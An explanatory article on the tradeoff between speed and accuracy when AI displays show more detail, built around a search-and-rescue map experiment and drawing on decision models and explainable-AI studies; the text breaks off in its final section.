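# How more detail on AI displays affects speed and accuracy in urgent decisions

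## What does a display trade when it shows more detail?

An AI display is any screen, map, headset view or written answer through which an AI system informs a person's decision. The same system can usually show a bare recommendation or add reasons, probabilities and the raw data behind them. A display's level of detail is how much it shows about any one thing. More detail gives people a better chance of noticing that the AI has made a mistake, but it takes time to absorb, and time is scarce in an emergency. Psychologists call it a speed–accuracy tradeoff when people decide more accurately but more slowly, or faster but with more errors. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked for this tradeoff in displays for drone operators, ship navigators and search planners, and have not always found it.

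A planner running the search for a lost hiker might have four teams ready to leave and need to choose immediately which four map segments to search. *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior* (Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues, 2022) notes that with delay, the search area grows and the chance of survival falls. An AI system has simulated the hiker's movements and can display the results in several ways. One map has four concentric rings around a starting point, marking the areas with a 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of containing the hiker. Another shows the simulated paths themselves. The planner can read the rings at a glance, but they don't show which direction the hiker is likely to have gone. The paths show where the simulated walks cluster, but the planner has to find the pattern among many overlapping lines. Wang (2023) built and tested both maps, along with two of intermediate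 detail, in the doctoral dissertation *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*.

### What a transparent display reveals

Both maps are transparent displays, meaning that each reveals something about what the AI is doing, why, or how sure it is. Many later studies start from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report from the US Army Research Laboratory. The report defines transparency as an interface's ability to support a person's "comprehension about an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". An agent here is a system that acts with some independence, such as a drone that plans its own route.

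Chen and colleagues sort the information into three levels. They adapted the scheme from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that shaped it. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, including the chance of success and the uncertainty around that estimate. For the search planner, level 1 might be a recommendation to send a team to the creek bed. Level 2 would then be the terrain and walking habits that make the creek bed a likely location, and level 3 would be the probability that the team will find the hiker there.

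Chen and colleagues number their levels but treat them as different aspects of the system, so a designer may leave one out. In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one below it. In Chen and colleagues' example, an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, and can decide well enough without the reasons.

Wang objects that the 2014 definition of transparency is ambiguous. It could refer to features of the screen, such as the presence of an explanation, or to what the user understands, and a designer can easily add an explanation that nobody understands. Wang treats transparency as the user's experience and measures it with ratings. When comparing displays, it is more convenient to define transparency by what a display shows and test separately whether people understood it.

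### Kind of information and amount of information

The three levels sort information by kind, but a designer also has to decide how much of each kind to show. Adding a success probability to a plain recommendation gives the user a new kind of information. The user gets more of the same kind if the display replaces the word "likely" with "70 percent", and more still if it shows probabilities for every point on the map.

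Wang tries to vary only the amount of detail across the maps. All of them show where the hiker may be, in increasing detail: the rings, a map that shades each search segment by its probability, a heat map that shows variation inside segments, and finally the individual paths. (The dissertation itself labels the paths the "lowest" level of detail.) But the kind of information also changes, because the paths show how the model arrives at its probabilities, which belongs to level 2 in the Army scheme, and the shaded map does not. Wang also concedes that content and form are hard to separate, since people may simply find a heat map nicer to look at.

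Other experiments deliberately vary both the amount and the type of information. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship navigators a collision-avoidance system with four levels of transparency that differed in both. This design can show whether a fuller display helps navigators, but if they slow down, it can't separate the effect of having more to read from that of having something new to think about.

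Not every kind of added information helps. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control study by Bass and colleagues in which colors and symbols for environmental uncertainty helped people, but adding projected flight paths did not significantly raise accuracy. Some reasons also take almost no time to read. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell, from the same Army report, vehicles that can reach a target sooner appear as larger icons, and the opacity of each icon shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The icons convey level 2 information without text, so an operator can see at a glance why the system passed over the nearest vehicle.

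### The classic tradeoff and the display tradeoff

In laboratory psychology, "speed–accuracy tradeoff" has a narrower meaning than in research on displays. It refers to one person's choice between answering sooner and looking longer at a single stimulus. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), a review of the field, traces the first demonstration of the tradeoff in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found an orderly relation between their accuracy and the time they took.

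The dominant explanation for the tradeoff between speed and accuracy is that people sample noisy evidence until the support for one answer passes a threshold. A high threshold gives the noise time to average out, so answers are slower but more often right. If the threshold is low, the person answers sooner, but a few misleading samples can cause an error. Instructions, deadlines and rewards can all move the threshold without changing what the person is shown.

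One scheme of rewards, which Heitz credits to Swensson, makes the terms of the exchange explicit. A correct answer earns *D* − *kT* points and an error costs *kT*, where *T* is the response time, *D* the value of being right and *k* the price of each unit of delay. Someone who is right with probability *p* therefore earns, on average,

$$pD - kT.$$

The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* compares two people, Rich and Amy. Rich answers correctly 95 percent of the time and takes 467 milliseconds, while Amy answers correctly 88 percent of the time and takes 422. Amy is 45 milliseconds faster but 7 percentage points less accurate. Under Swensson's rewards, that trade is worthwhile only if every 10 milliseconds of delay reduces the reward by more than about 1.6 percent of the value of a correct answer.

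Changing the display is a different operation, because the information itself differs. Psychologists often describe how accuracy grows with time by a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. In one common form,

$$a(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta,$$

where *a* is accuracy above the level of guessing, *δ* the time a person needs before doing any better than a guess, *β* the rate of improvement after that, and *λ* the ceiling. In the classic tradeoff a person picks a point on one such curve. A new display can change all three quantities and so give the person a new curve.

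Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner can start using the rings after 5 seconds but will choose well at most 70 percent of the time, however long they look. The paths take 20 seconds to start making sense but eventually lead to good choices 90 percent of the time. A planner with 15 seconds should have the rings, and one with several minutes should have the paths. Another display might beat both if people could read it sooner and learn more from it. A shift of threshold alone can't produce that result, because it always improves speed at the expense of accuracy or the reverse.

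This makes experiments on displays hard to interpret. Most report one average time and one average accuracy for each display. Heitz calls such averages a snapshot, and cites a 1977 warning by Wickelgren that they are ambiguous when the conditions also encourage different thresholds. If people are slower and more accurate with the paths, perhaps the paths hold better information. Or perhaps a complicated map just makes people more careful, and they would have done as well with the rings if they had looked at them for as long. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the time available for each display. Heitz and Engle varied the time in a letter-recognition task, setting deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds for people with high and low working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds). The two groups did equally badly at the shortest deadlines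 and appeared to reach the same maximum accuracy, differing only in how quickly they improved between those points.

A burden can also reduce either speed or accuracy, depending on which one people are trying to protect. Knight and Kantowitz (1974), in *Speed-accuracy tradeoff in double stimulation*, presented two signals in quick succession and rewarded either accuracy or speed. As the gap between the signals shrank, people rewarded for accuracy made their first response more slowly but stayed accurate, while those rewarded for speed barely slowed but made more errors. An overloaded display might likewise slow planners who feel free to take their time and lead those in a hurry to make more errors.

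### Four outcomes that can move apart

Response time, measured from when the information appears to when the person decides, is only part of the time that using an AI system takes. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, divide the total time into writing the request, waiting for the answer, and reading and using the answer. Waiting took under 3 seconds. On one logic problem, where the chatbot tended to give wordy answers that were hard to follow, people spent 114 seconds longer reading and using the answer than writing the request, and they finished later than people who had no AI.

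Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on attention and working memory. A workload rating is the person's own score of how demanding the task was, usually given on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. The rating does not always match the load. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 novice programmers read code with and without a chatbot while a small motor buzzed against the shoulder or arm every few seconds. The programmers pressed a button at each buzz, and people press more slowly when their cognitive load is higher. With the chatbot, their presses were 11.2 percent slower, but their workload ratings did not change. Their presses were still 6.9 percent slower during a quiz afterwards, when the chatbot was no longer available.

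People can also find a task easier without doing it any faster. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 836 people did simple tasks alone or with a chatbot. Those with the chatbot rated the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, but overall they were no faster. Both experiments compared AI help with no AI help, so neither tested the effect of adding detail to a display. Still, they give a reason to distrust any claim that a display saves time or attention when the only evidence is that people found it easy.

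Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that a transparent display should not aim to raise trust. If the system is unreliable, people who see more of its workings should trust it less. The opposite failure is rejecting advice that is right, and a display can reduce one failure while increasing the other. For example, if an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, users who accept all its advice make 90 correct decisions. If a more detailed display led them to correct 5 of the 10 errors but also to overrule 5 good recommendations, overreliance would halve, but they would still make 90 correct decisions.

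So there is no reason to expect the four outcomes to improve together. An explanation that exposes a mistake still takes time to read. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, but say the system can offset part of the rise by doing calculations for the person, such as the odds of success. A sparse display may be quick to use but still feel hard, because the person has to work out what it omits. Wang found that participants were slowest with the paths but rated the rings more demanding than the shaded map.

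### Urgency in the world and timers in the laboratory

Delay makes the outcome of an emergency worse, but how quickly varies enormously. Wang gives 51 hours as the point after which the chances of finding a lost person alive decline significantly, and about four hours as the time a team needs to cover a typical 40-acre segment. An extra minute with the map is therefore well worth spending if it keeps one team out of the wrong segment. Avalanche victims have far less time. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* recounts an analysis of Swiss accidents from 1981 to 1991, in which people under the snow had a 92 percent chance of survival in the first 15 minutes and a 30 percent chance at 35 minutes. That is a loss of about 3 percentage points a minute, so a display would have to be very informative to justify a minute of reading.

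People are under time pressure when a deadline, a visible timer or a penalty for delay makes them decide sooner than they otherwise would. Experimenters can create this pressure deliberately. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) had 39 people read texts under limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. They read 192 words a minute under the 30-second limit and 166 under the 90-second limit, and they skipped more of the text when they had 30 seconds. A clock that participants can't see, like the one Yu and colleagues used, measures response time without adding pressure.

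A countdown may not reproduce the stress of a real emergency. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, describes how stress can sharpen clinicians who feel able to handle the situation but can impair working memory and recall in those who don't. It also cites studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to look at the case before seeing them, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. Whether time is short before or after the suggestion may therefore matter as much as the total time available.

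Even the basic link between speed and accuracy is looser outside the laboratory. In *Speed accuracy tradeoff?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2020) note that experiments have verified the tradeoff extensively, but that it is less clear whether it holds when no experimenter controls the time pressure. In the published version, *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (2022), they report that response time typically predicts accuracy only weakly in data collected without that control. One likely reason is that people slow down on the questions they find hard, which are also the ones they tend to get wrong. A log of real searches could have the same problem, because the planners who studied the map longest might have had the hardest cases.

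## Why can extra detail either slow people down or speed them up?

To use an AI system's advice, a person has to find the relevant item on the display, read it, combine it with what else they know, check whether the advice is sound, and act. Extra detail usually adds reading time, but it can also replace work the person would otherwise do in their head. If it saves more time than it takes to read, the decision gets faster.

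### Where detail adds time and where it saves time

People tend to take longer to find the relevant item on a cluttered screen, though a highlight can direct them straight to it. Extra detail also takes longer to read, unless something like an icon conveys it at a glance. Extra detail is likely to save the most time when people are combining the information.

*A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) splits decisions into small mental steps, such as reading a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. In one of its examples, an employer chooses among four job candidates with scores for leadership, creativity and experience. The employer multiplies each score by the importance of that quality, adds up the results for each candidate and picks the highest total, which takes 24 readings, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons. If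 a computer also displayed the four totals, the screen would hold more information, but an employer who relied on them would need only 4 readings and 3 comparisons.

Bettman and colleagues tested whether such counts predict effort by training seven adults to follow six decision rules, some much simpler than this one, and having them make 20 choices with each. The average choice took 22 seconds with two qualities per candidate and 41 seconds with four. A weighted count of the steps predicted both the times and the participants' ratings of effort well. Slower choices were also slightly more likely to be wrong, perhaps because a longer calculation allows more mistakes. A display that does the arithmetic could therefore make people both faster and more accurate. However, the software made participants open the numbers one at a time in a fixed order, and people who can choose their own method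 may skip many of the steps.

How extra detail affects the time spent checking depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose the search planner from the earlier example would have accepted a bare recommendation to search the creek bed. Showing the reasons slows this planner's decision by adding material to read and think about. A more skeptical planner might have worked through the terrain and the hiker's habits from scratch before sending a team, and the same reasons could save most of that work. Once the planner has decided, acting should take about as long with or without the reasons on the display.

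*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) found that explanations made people much faster. In the experiment, 246 medical students judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, once without an explanation and once with each of five types. Without an explanation, they took 73 seconds on average and were right 49 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. With an outline around the area the system marked as relevant, they took 35 seconds and were right 87 percent of the time, presumably because they didn't have to search the whole image. A general account of how the system works helped much less, although Herm describes it as the most informative type. With that account, students took 52 seconds and were right 55 percent of the time.

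These students were novices who couldn't do the task unaided, so they had a lot of fruitless effort to avoid. An experienced radiologist might have much less. Herm also notes that finishing quickly can be a sign of overreliance. The reported accuracy combines results from all the images, so it can't show whether the students would have noticed a misleading outline.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants watched a video, looked at images and assembled an answer from lists. They took 3.55 minutes per scenario with explanations and 3.68 minutes without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Individual times varied so much (standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.1 minutes) that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few seconds. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations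 do* (2025) reports that each of three explanation formats lowered people's ratings of mental demand and effort by about the same amount, though not necessarily their cognitive load.

The type of reasoning an explanation requires can also matter. Participants in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) felt that deductive (rule-based) explanations required more thinking than inductive (example-based) ones. So two explanations of the same length may take different amounts of time to use.

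### A model of deliberation

The drift-diffusion model is a standard mathematical form of the idea that people sample noisy evidence until one answer has enough support. It represents a choice between two options as a running tally that starts at zero. Evidence moves the tally toward the correct option at an average rate *v*, called the drift, while random noise pushes it in both directions. The person chooses correctly if the tally reaches +*a* first and wrongly if it reaches −*a* first. The drift is high when the evidence is informative, and the boundary *a* is high when the person is cautious.

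Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for how often the person is right and how long they deliberate on average. With the noise set to one unit, these are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean deliberation} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av),$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as *av* grows. Deliberation is only part of the response time. As van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, explain, the model adds a separate "non-decision time" for processes such as preparing and making the response. For a display, it is natural to count the time spent reading there too, as long as the person reads first and deliberates afterwards.

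This example uses invented numbers. One unit of time is 10 seconds, and a more detailed display doubles the drift from 0.5 to 1.0. The table shows the result for a hasty person and a cautious one.

| Person | Less detailed display (*v* = 0.5) | More detailed display (*v* = 1.0) | Deliberation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty (*a* = 1) | 73% correct, 9.2 seconds | 88% correct, 7.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
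| Cautious (*a* = 2) | 88% correct, 30.5 seconds | 98% correct, 19.3 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

The detail slows the hasty person only if it adds more than 1.6 seconds of reading. If it adds 5 seconds, the hasty person finishes 3.4 seconds later than before and the cautious person finishes 6.2 seconds sooner. The same display can slow one user and speed up another, even though both read it equally fast and both become more accurate. The cautious person saves more time because they were going to gather more evidence anyway, and each piece is more informative with the added detail.

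The table also shows how much time it takes to gain accuracy through caution alone. With the less detailed display, the hasty person could raise their accuracy from 73 to 88 percent by doubling their boundary, but would deliberate for 21 seconds longer. With the more detailed display, they reach 88 percent and deliberate for less time than they did before doubling it.

People may adjust their boundary when the display changes. If the hasty person accepts being right 73 percent of the time, they can halve their boundary on seeing the better display and deliberate for only 2.3 seconds. Lowering the boundary is more dangerous if the display makes them more confident without giving them better information. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) applies the drift-diffusion model to decisions made with AI, and suggests that high expectations of an AI system may lower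 the boundary. If the boundary halves while the drift stays at 0.5, deliberation falls to 2.4 seconds and accuracy to 62 percent.

Extra detail can also make people slower and less accurate. If irrelevant items distract the hasty person and halve the drift to 0.25, accuracy again falls to 62 percent, but deliberation rises to 9.8 seconds, not counting any extra reading time.

Using a 10-second unit takes the model beyond its usual range. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices between two options, although it cites one application to a task that takes several seconds. A search planner chooses among many segments and can go back to the map while thinking. The formulas are therefore better at showing which way a change in the display pushes a decision than at predicting how many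 seconds the decision will take.

### When checking is worth the trouble

The drift-diffusion model treats the display as evidence about which option is right. When the AI has already recommended an option, detail helps mainly by letting people catch its mistakes, so the benefit depends on how often it makes them. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. The change in accuracy that a more detailed display brings is

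$$\text{gain} = e \times (\text{rise in errors caught}) - (1-e) \times (\text{rise in good advice rejected}).$$

"Caught" has to mean that the person replaces the wrong answer with the right one.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the detail leads people to catch 30 more of every 100 errors and to reject 2 more of every 100 good recommendations. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, accuracy rises by 0.20 × 30 − 0.80 × 2 = 4.4 percentage points. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time, accuracy falls by about 1.4 points (0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 2 = −1.36). People check equally well in both cases, but when the AI is rarely wrong, they have few errors to catch and many good recommendations to reject by mistake. With these numbers, the detail improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 6.25 percent of the time.

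People also spend time checking every recommendation, including the correct ones. If each check takes 10 seconds, catching one additional error takes just under 3 minutes of checking when the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and about 28 minutes when it is wrong 2 percent of the time. A display that suits an unreliable system may therefore be a poor choice after the system improves, even if the task and users stay the same.

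*Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes two reasons people may do badly with advice: they can't tell good advice from bad, or they are generally too willing or too reluctant to accept it. In its model, getting better at telling good advice from bad always raises accuracy, while a general willingness to accept advice helps if the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt if it is less accurate. Detail that merely makes people suspicious will increase both terms of the formula above. Ideally, detail would help people catch more errors without making them reject more good advice.

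*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) shows how the two terms can cancel out. In its experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in 25 percent of cases. Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted to see the advice.

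When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time if they saw its advice immediately, compared with 27 percent if they had to do something first. By the formula, catching those errors should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it went from 56 to 57 percent, which was not a significant change. This implies that those who had to do something first lost about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right. On the questions it got wrong, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, so even those who had to do something first relied on it too much.

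Both groups could see the same explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of more checking, not of more detail.

### Working memory and the transparency paradox

Working memory limits how much detail a person can combine. A common estimate, from the psychologist Nelson Cowan, is that people can hold about four items in mind at once. In a pilot of their hiring task, Bettman and colleagues found that problems with more than four qualities per candidate were extremely difficult, especially when people had to weight and add the scores. Someone who can't hold all the details in mind has to reread, which takes time, or leave something out, which risks an error.

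The effect of extra detail depends largely on how much a person must hold in mind at once, which can be much less than the amount on the screen. A planner can see a cluster of simulated paths as a single shape, but might struggle with six probabilities on six separate pages. The new information also has to fit how the person already thinks about the problem. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared no explanation with increasingly detailed ones in breast cancer diagnosis. Cognitive load rose in one condition, which the paper attributes to the added information being different in kind and taking more effort to interpret and apply.

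These limits are one explanation for what some writers call the transparency paradox, in which disclosing more can leave people understanding less. For example, a long privacy notice may contain everything a customer needs to know but inform almost nobody, because the important sentence is hard to find. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for cases where the same information helps people in one context and harms them in another.

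Neither version is a true paradox once we account for the drawbacks of reading and checking. In the drift-diffusion illustration, the same 5 seconds of reading made one person slower and the other faster overall, and the same checking helped when the AI was unreliable but hurt when it was reliable. Margondai and Mouloua propose an additional mechanism, in which too much explanation wears down the user's autonomy.

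### The autonomy account

Margondai and Mouloua use "autonomy" to mean a person's sense of control over their decisions. In their theory, an explanation that mentions factors the user had overlooked makes the user question their own judgment. This self-questioning uses up working memory and makes the user feel less in control, and eventually they stop using the AI's help. This could happen even if the explanation is correct and the user trusts the AI.

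The theory describes the sense of control as a quantity that fluctuates randomly around a trend. The trend depends on the amount of information *I*:

$$\mu(I) = \mu_0 - \beta I - \gamma I^2.$$

Here *μ*₀ is the rate at which the sense of control grows when there is no explanation, and *β* and *γ* set how quickly information reduces it. With Margondai and Mouloua's values, the sense of control grows when the information level is below about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5 and shrinks above that. At level 4, the average simulated user gives up after about 25 minutes.

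The model predicts that people's average sense of control will fall exponentially when they receive a lot of explanation, and that differences between people will grow over time. It also predicts that people will give up sooner if they get more information, and later if they have more working memory. The logarithms of their ratings of control are predicted to follow a bell curve.

Margondai and Mouloua report that thousands of simulated users behaved as predicted. But those users followed the same equations that produced the predictions, so the simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't show whether people behave that way. The study had no human participants, though a test of the first four predictions with people is under way.

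The most practical claim is that a moderate amount of information produces the best decisions. That result comes from an assumption. The model sets decision quality to

$$Q(I) = Q_{\max}\, I\, e^{-\beta_Q I^2},$$

a formula that rises and then falls whatever the user's sense of control. Margondai and Mouloua report that quality peaks at an information level of 2. With their stated value of 0.04 for *β*<sub>Q</sub>, however, the formula peaks at about 3.5, so the recommended level doesn't follow from the model as they describe it.

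Their advice for deadlines is also doubtful. They recommend giving more information as a deadline approaches, on the grounds that information becomes more valuable as time runs out. But the model leaves out the time it takes to read, and an explanation is useless to someone who can't finish reading it in time.

The studies cited for the theory give it little support. Margondai and Mouloua write that physicians performed at 55 percent with global explanations, which describe how the system works in general, and at 81 to 87 percent with local ones, which concern the case at hand. They attribute these figures to *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), which compared five kinds of machine learning algorithm by performance and by how explainable users found them. The figures match those from Herm's later X-ray experiment, whose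 participants were medical students. In that experiment, participants were faster, more accurate and reported less effort with every type of explanation, including the global one, than with none. This is hard to reconcile with the theory's assumption that workload rises steadily with information.

Buçinca and colleagues are also cited in the theory as finding that performance improves and then declines as explanations grow (an inverted U), and that participants felt overwhelmed. Their meal experiment did not compare increasing amounts of explanation, so it couldn't have found such a curve. Participants rated the task hardest without AI, at 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.85 with either kind of AI help. They also rated trust, preference and the system's complexity, but not their sense of control. The experiment does give some support to the theory's claim that the timing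 of advice matters, since designs that made people wait or answer first reduced overreliance.

Margondai and Mouloua link mental load to the sense of control by relying on a review by Rossetti and colleagues of the sense of agency in schizophrenia. None of these studies tested whether an AI's explanations make people feel less in control.

Even if later experiments find an inverted U, loss of autonomy might not be the cause. If each new item on a display takes as long to read as the last but is less informative, then the accuracy of someone with limited time would first rise and then fall as reading left less time to think, whether or not they felt in control. The autonomy account would have better support if people with plenty of time to read still felt less in control, and made worse decisions, when they got more detail.

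## What did the search and rescue experiment find?

In search and rescue, the claim that more detail makes people slower but more accurate rests on one experiment with 25 students. Wang describes it at length in the dissertation, and a short conference paper from the same year presents the same data. According to the paper's abstract, people were more accurate but slower with the simulated paths. There is good evidence that they were slower, but much weaker evidence that they were more accurate. The display that slowed people down may still have led to the faster search.

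### How the model simulates a lost hiker

Wang presents the four displays as views of one agent-based model, which simulates a hiker wandering across a real map. The experiment used an early version from 2019. Hashimoto and colleagues published a fuller version in 2022 that works on the same principle.

The 2022 model divides a map 20 kilometers wide into squares about 7 meters wide. At each step, the simulated hiker does one of six things: walk randomly, follow a feature such as a trail or stream, keep going in one direction, stay put, climb for a better view, or backtrack. The choice is random, but the odds depend on the type of lost person. Each run produces one path. After hundreds of runs, the model uses the share of simulated hikers in an area at a given time as the probability that the real hiker is there.

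Hashimoto and colleagues estimated how likely hikers are to use each of the six behaviors by testing 462 mixes of the behaviors on each of 65 real incidents, with 500 runs per mix. In the average of the best-fitting mixes, the hiker keeps going in one direction 56 percent of the time and follows trails and similar features 38 percent of the time. The researchers then left out each incident in turn and fitted a mix to the other 64. In 38 of the 65 cases, the fitted mix matched the omitted incident better than 95 percent of the original mixes did.

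This test is weaker than a search planner would want. The incident records don't show where the hiker was at any given time, so the test measures how close each simulated path came, at any point in 100 simulated hours, to the place where searchers found the hiker. A path that passed the spot on the first day and then led away from it still counts as a good match. The model could therefore pass the test and still give a misleading map for the hour when a search begins.

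The rings are cruder but are based on far more data. Planners take the distances from tables of past searches, sorted by type of person. Koester (2025) reports in *LPB2 Updates* that the database has 532,816 incidents, up from about 145,000 in the previous version. But the rings take almost no account of terrain, and they are based on the assumption that the person has stopped moving by the time the search starts.

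### Four displays and a simulated search

The displays, from least to most detailed, were the rings, the map with shaded segments (which Wang calls the weighted map), the heat map and the simulated paths.

The participants were university students with an average age of 25, who took part through an online meeting. After a practice search, each did four simulated searches, one with each display, in an order that varied from person to person. In each round, they assigned four teams to segments of the map, and the screen then showed whether the teams had found nothing, a clue, or the hiker. The search ended when they found the hiker or had used five rounds. They were told to search as quickly as possible and in as few rounds as possible, but they had no deadline.

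Wang measured accuracy by the number of rounds needed to find the hiker, and scored a search as six if the hiker was still missing after five. Wang measured speed by the time per round, from one press of the button to the next. This includes the time spent looking at the previous round's results and moving the teams, as well as reading the display and deciding. After each search, the participants also rated their understanding of the model and their trust in it on seven-point scales.

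| Display | Median time per round (minutes) | Median rating of understanding | Median rating of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Weighted map | 0.40 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Heat map | 0.42 | 5.8 | 5.17 |
| Simulated paths | 0.56 | 5 | 5.33 |

(The times must be in minutes, since nobody can place four teams in half a second and the whole session lasted about an hour and a half.)

People were slower with the paths, taking about 34 seconds per round compared with about 25 for the other displays. The overall difference in time was statistically significant (p = .013), as was the difference between the paths and each of the other displays. But time did not rise steadily with detail. People were about as fast with the heat map as with the rings, even though the heat map shows much more.

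The result for accuracy is less certain. The median was 3 rounds with the paths and 6 with the rings, but the overall test for a difference among the four displays gave p = .06, just above the usual cutoff of .05. Because there are six pairs of displays, Wang required p to be below .008 for any one pair, to guard against chance findings. The difference between paths and rings had a p of .015, which the conference paper calls "marginal" by relaxing the requirement to .016. The dissertation also calls the difference between the heat map and the rings marginal, although its p of .028 doesn't meet even the relaxed requirement.

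The difference between the two medians is also smaller than it looks. With the rings, the median was 6, but nobody played a sixth round, so at least 13 of the 25 participants never found the hiker. With the paths, the median was 3, so at least 13 found the hiker within three rounds. That would be a large improvement if it held up, but it doesn't mean that a typical successful search took twice as long with the rings.

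### How much of the accuracy was luck?

A planner can make the best possible choice and still not find anyone. Suppose the four most likely segments have probabilities of 10, 8, 7 and 5 percent. Sending teams to all four is the right decision, but it will fail at least 70 percent of the time. In real searches, a team can also be unlucky and walk past the person, so Koester multiplies the probability that the person is in the area by the probability that the team there will detect them.

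A planner with a 25 percent chance of finding the hiker in each round would finish in one or two rounds 44 percent of the time and fail after all five rounds 24 percent of the time. This planner's scores would range from 1 to 6 with no change in skill or display. Each participant did only one search per display, so luck was unlikely to even out.

Wang also recorded something less exposed to luck: how closely people's choices agreed with the model. For each assignment, this measure is

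$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{probability of the chosen segment}}{\text{highest probability among the segments still available}}.$$

Someone who picks a segment with a 6 percent chance of containing the hiker when one with a 10 percent chance is available gets an agreement score of 0.6, whether or not the hiker is there. The median score was 0.27 with the rings, 0.72 with the heat map and 0.69 with the paths. Both of the more detailed displays differed significantly from the rings, but not from each other.

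I think this is better evidence that the rings led to poorer choices than the number of rounds is, provided the model is right. It is unsurprising, because the rings don't show which direction the model favors. But agreement with the model doesn't measure whether people would notice when it is wrong. Wang did not vary the model's reliability, so the experiment doesn't test whether more detail reduces overreliance.

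### Which display was the most demanding?

In the conference paper, the "highest" level of detail means the rings, the least detailed of the four displays. The paper reports that this level produced the highest workload, so the result is not evidence against crowded displays. Median overall workload was 2.67 with the rings and 1.83 with the weighted map, the only pair that differed significantly.

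The conference paper on the experiment describes the rings as more demanding than the other three displays, while the dissertation on the same experiment describes the weighted map as less demanding than the other three. A single significant difference between the rings and the weighted map does not establish either claim.

The rating for mental demand is more informative than overall workload, which averages six ratings. Median mental demand was 2 for the weighted map and 3 for both the rings and the paths, and both differences were significant. Wang attributes this to the weighted map's fit with the task. Planners have to choose segments, and the map gives each segment one shade. With the rings they have to guess which segments are better, and with the paths they have to judge where the lines are densest. So people may find a display demanding because it omits too much information or because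 they have to combine too much of it themselves.

All of these comparisons are weakened by the timing of the ratings, which people gave after each search, when they already knew whether they had found the hiker. Across the 100 searches, workload correlated strongly with the number of rounds (.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), and people who needed more rounds also reported less trust (−.55) and less understanding (−.46). More than half of the participants had just failed when they rated the rings, so their low opinion of the display may partly reflect disappointment or the effort of playing all five rounds.

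It is also unclear whether slower rounds felt harder. The conference paper gives a moderately strong, statistically significant correlation of .50 between workload and time per round, but the dissertation gives .16, which is not significant. Both figures are supposed to describe the same 100 searches, so at least one must be wrong, and it would be unwise to rely on either.

Wang treats the ratings of understanding as evidence for the transparency paradox because the ratings rose from the rings to the heat map and then fell with the paths. The drop from 5.8 to 5 was significant, but it came mainly from one of the six questions, which asked how easy it was to notice where the lost person was likely to be. Ratings for the heat map and the paths did not differ significantly on the other five, including whether people understood why the model looked as it did. The participants seem to have found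 the paths harder to read, which isn't the same as understanding the model less, and nobody tested what they knew about it.

Trust showed no such drop. It was lower with the rings than with any other display, and about equal among the other three.

### Is this a speed–accuracy tradeoff?

The choice between the rings and the paths looks like a tradeoff. With the paths, people took about 9 seconds longer per round, but they agreed more with the model and may have needed fewer rounds.

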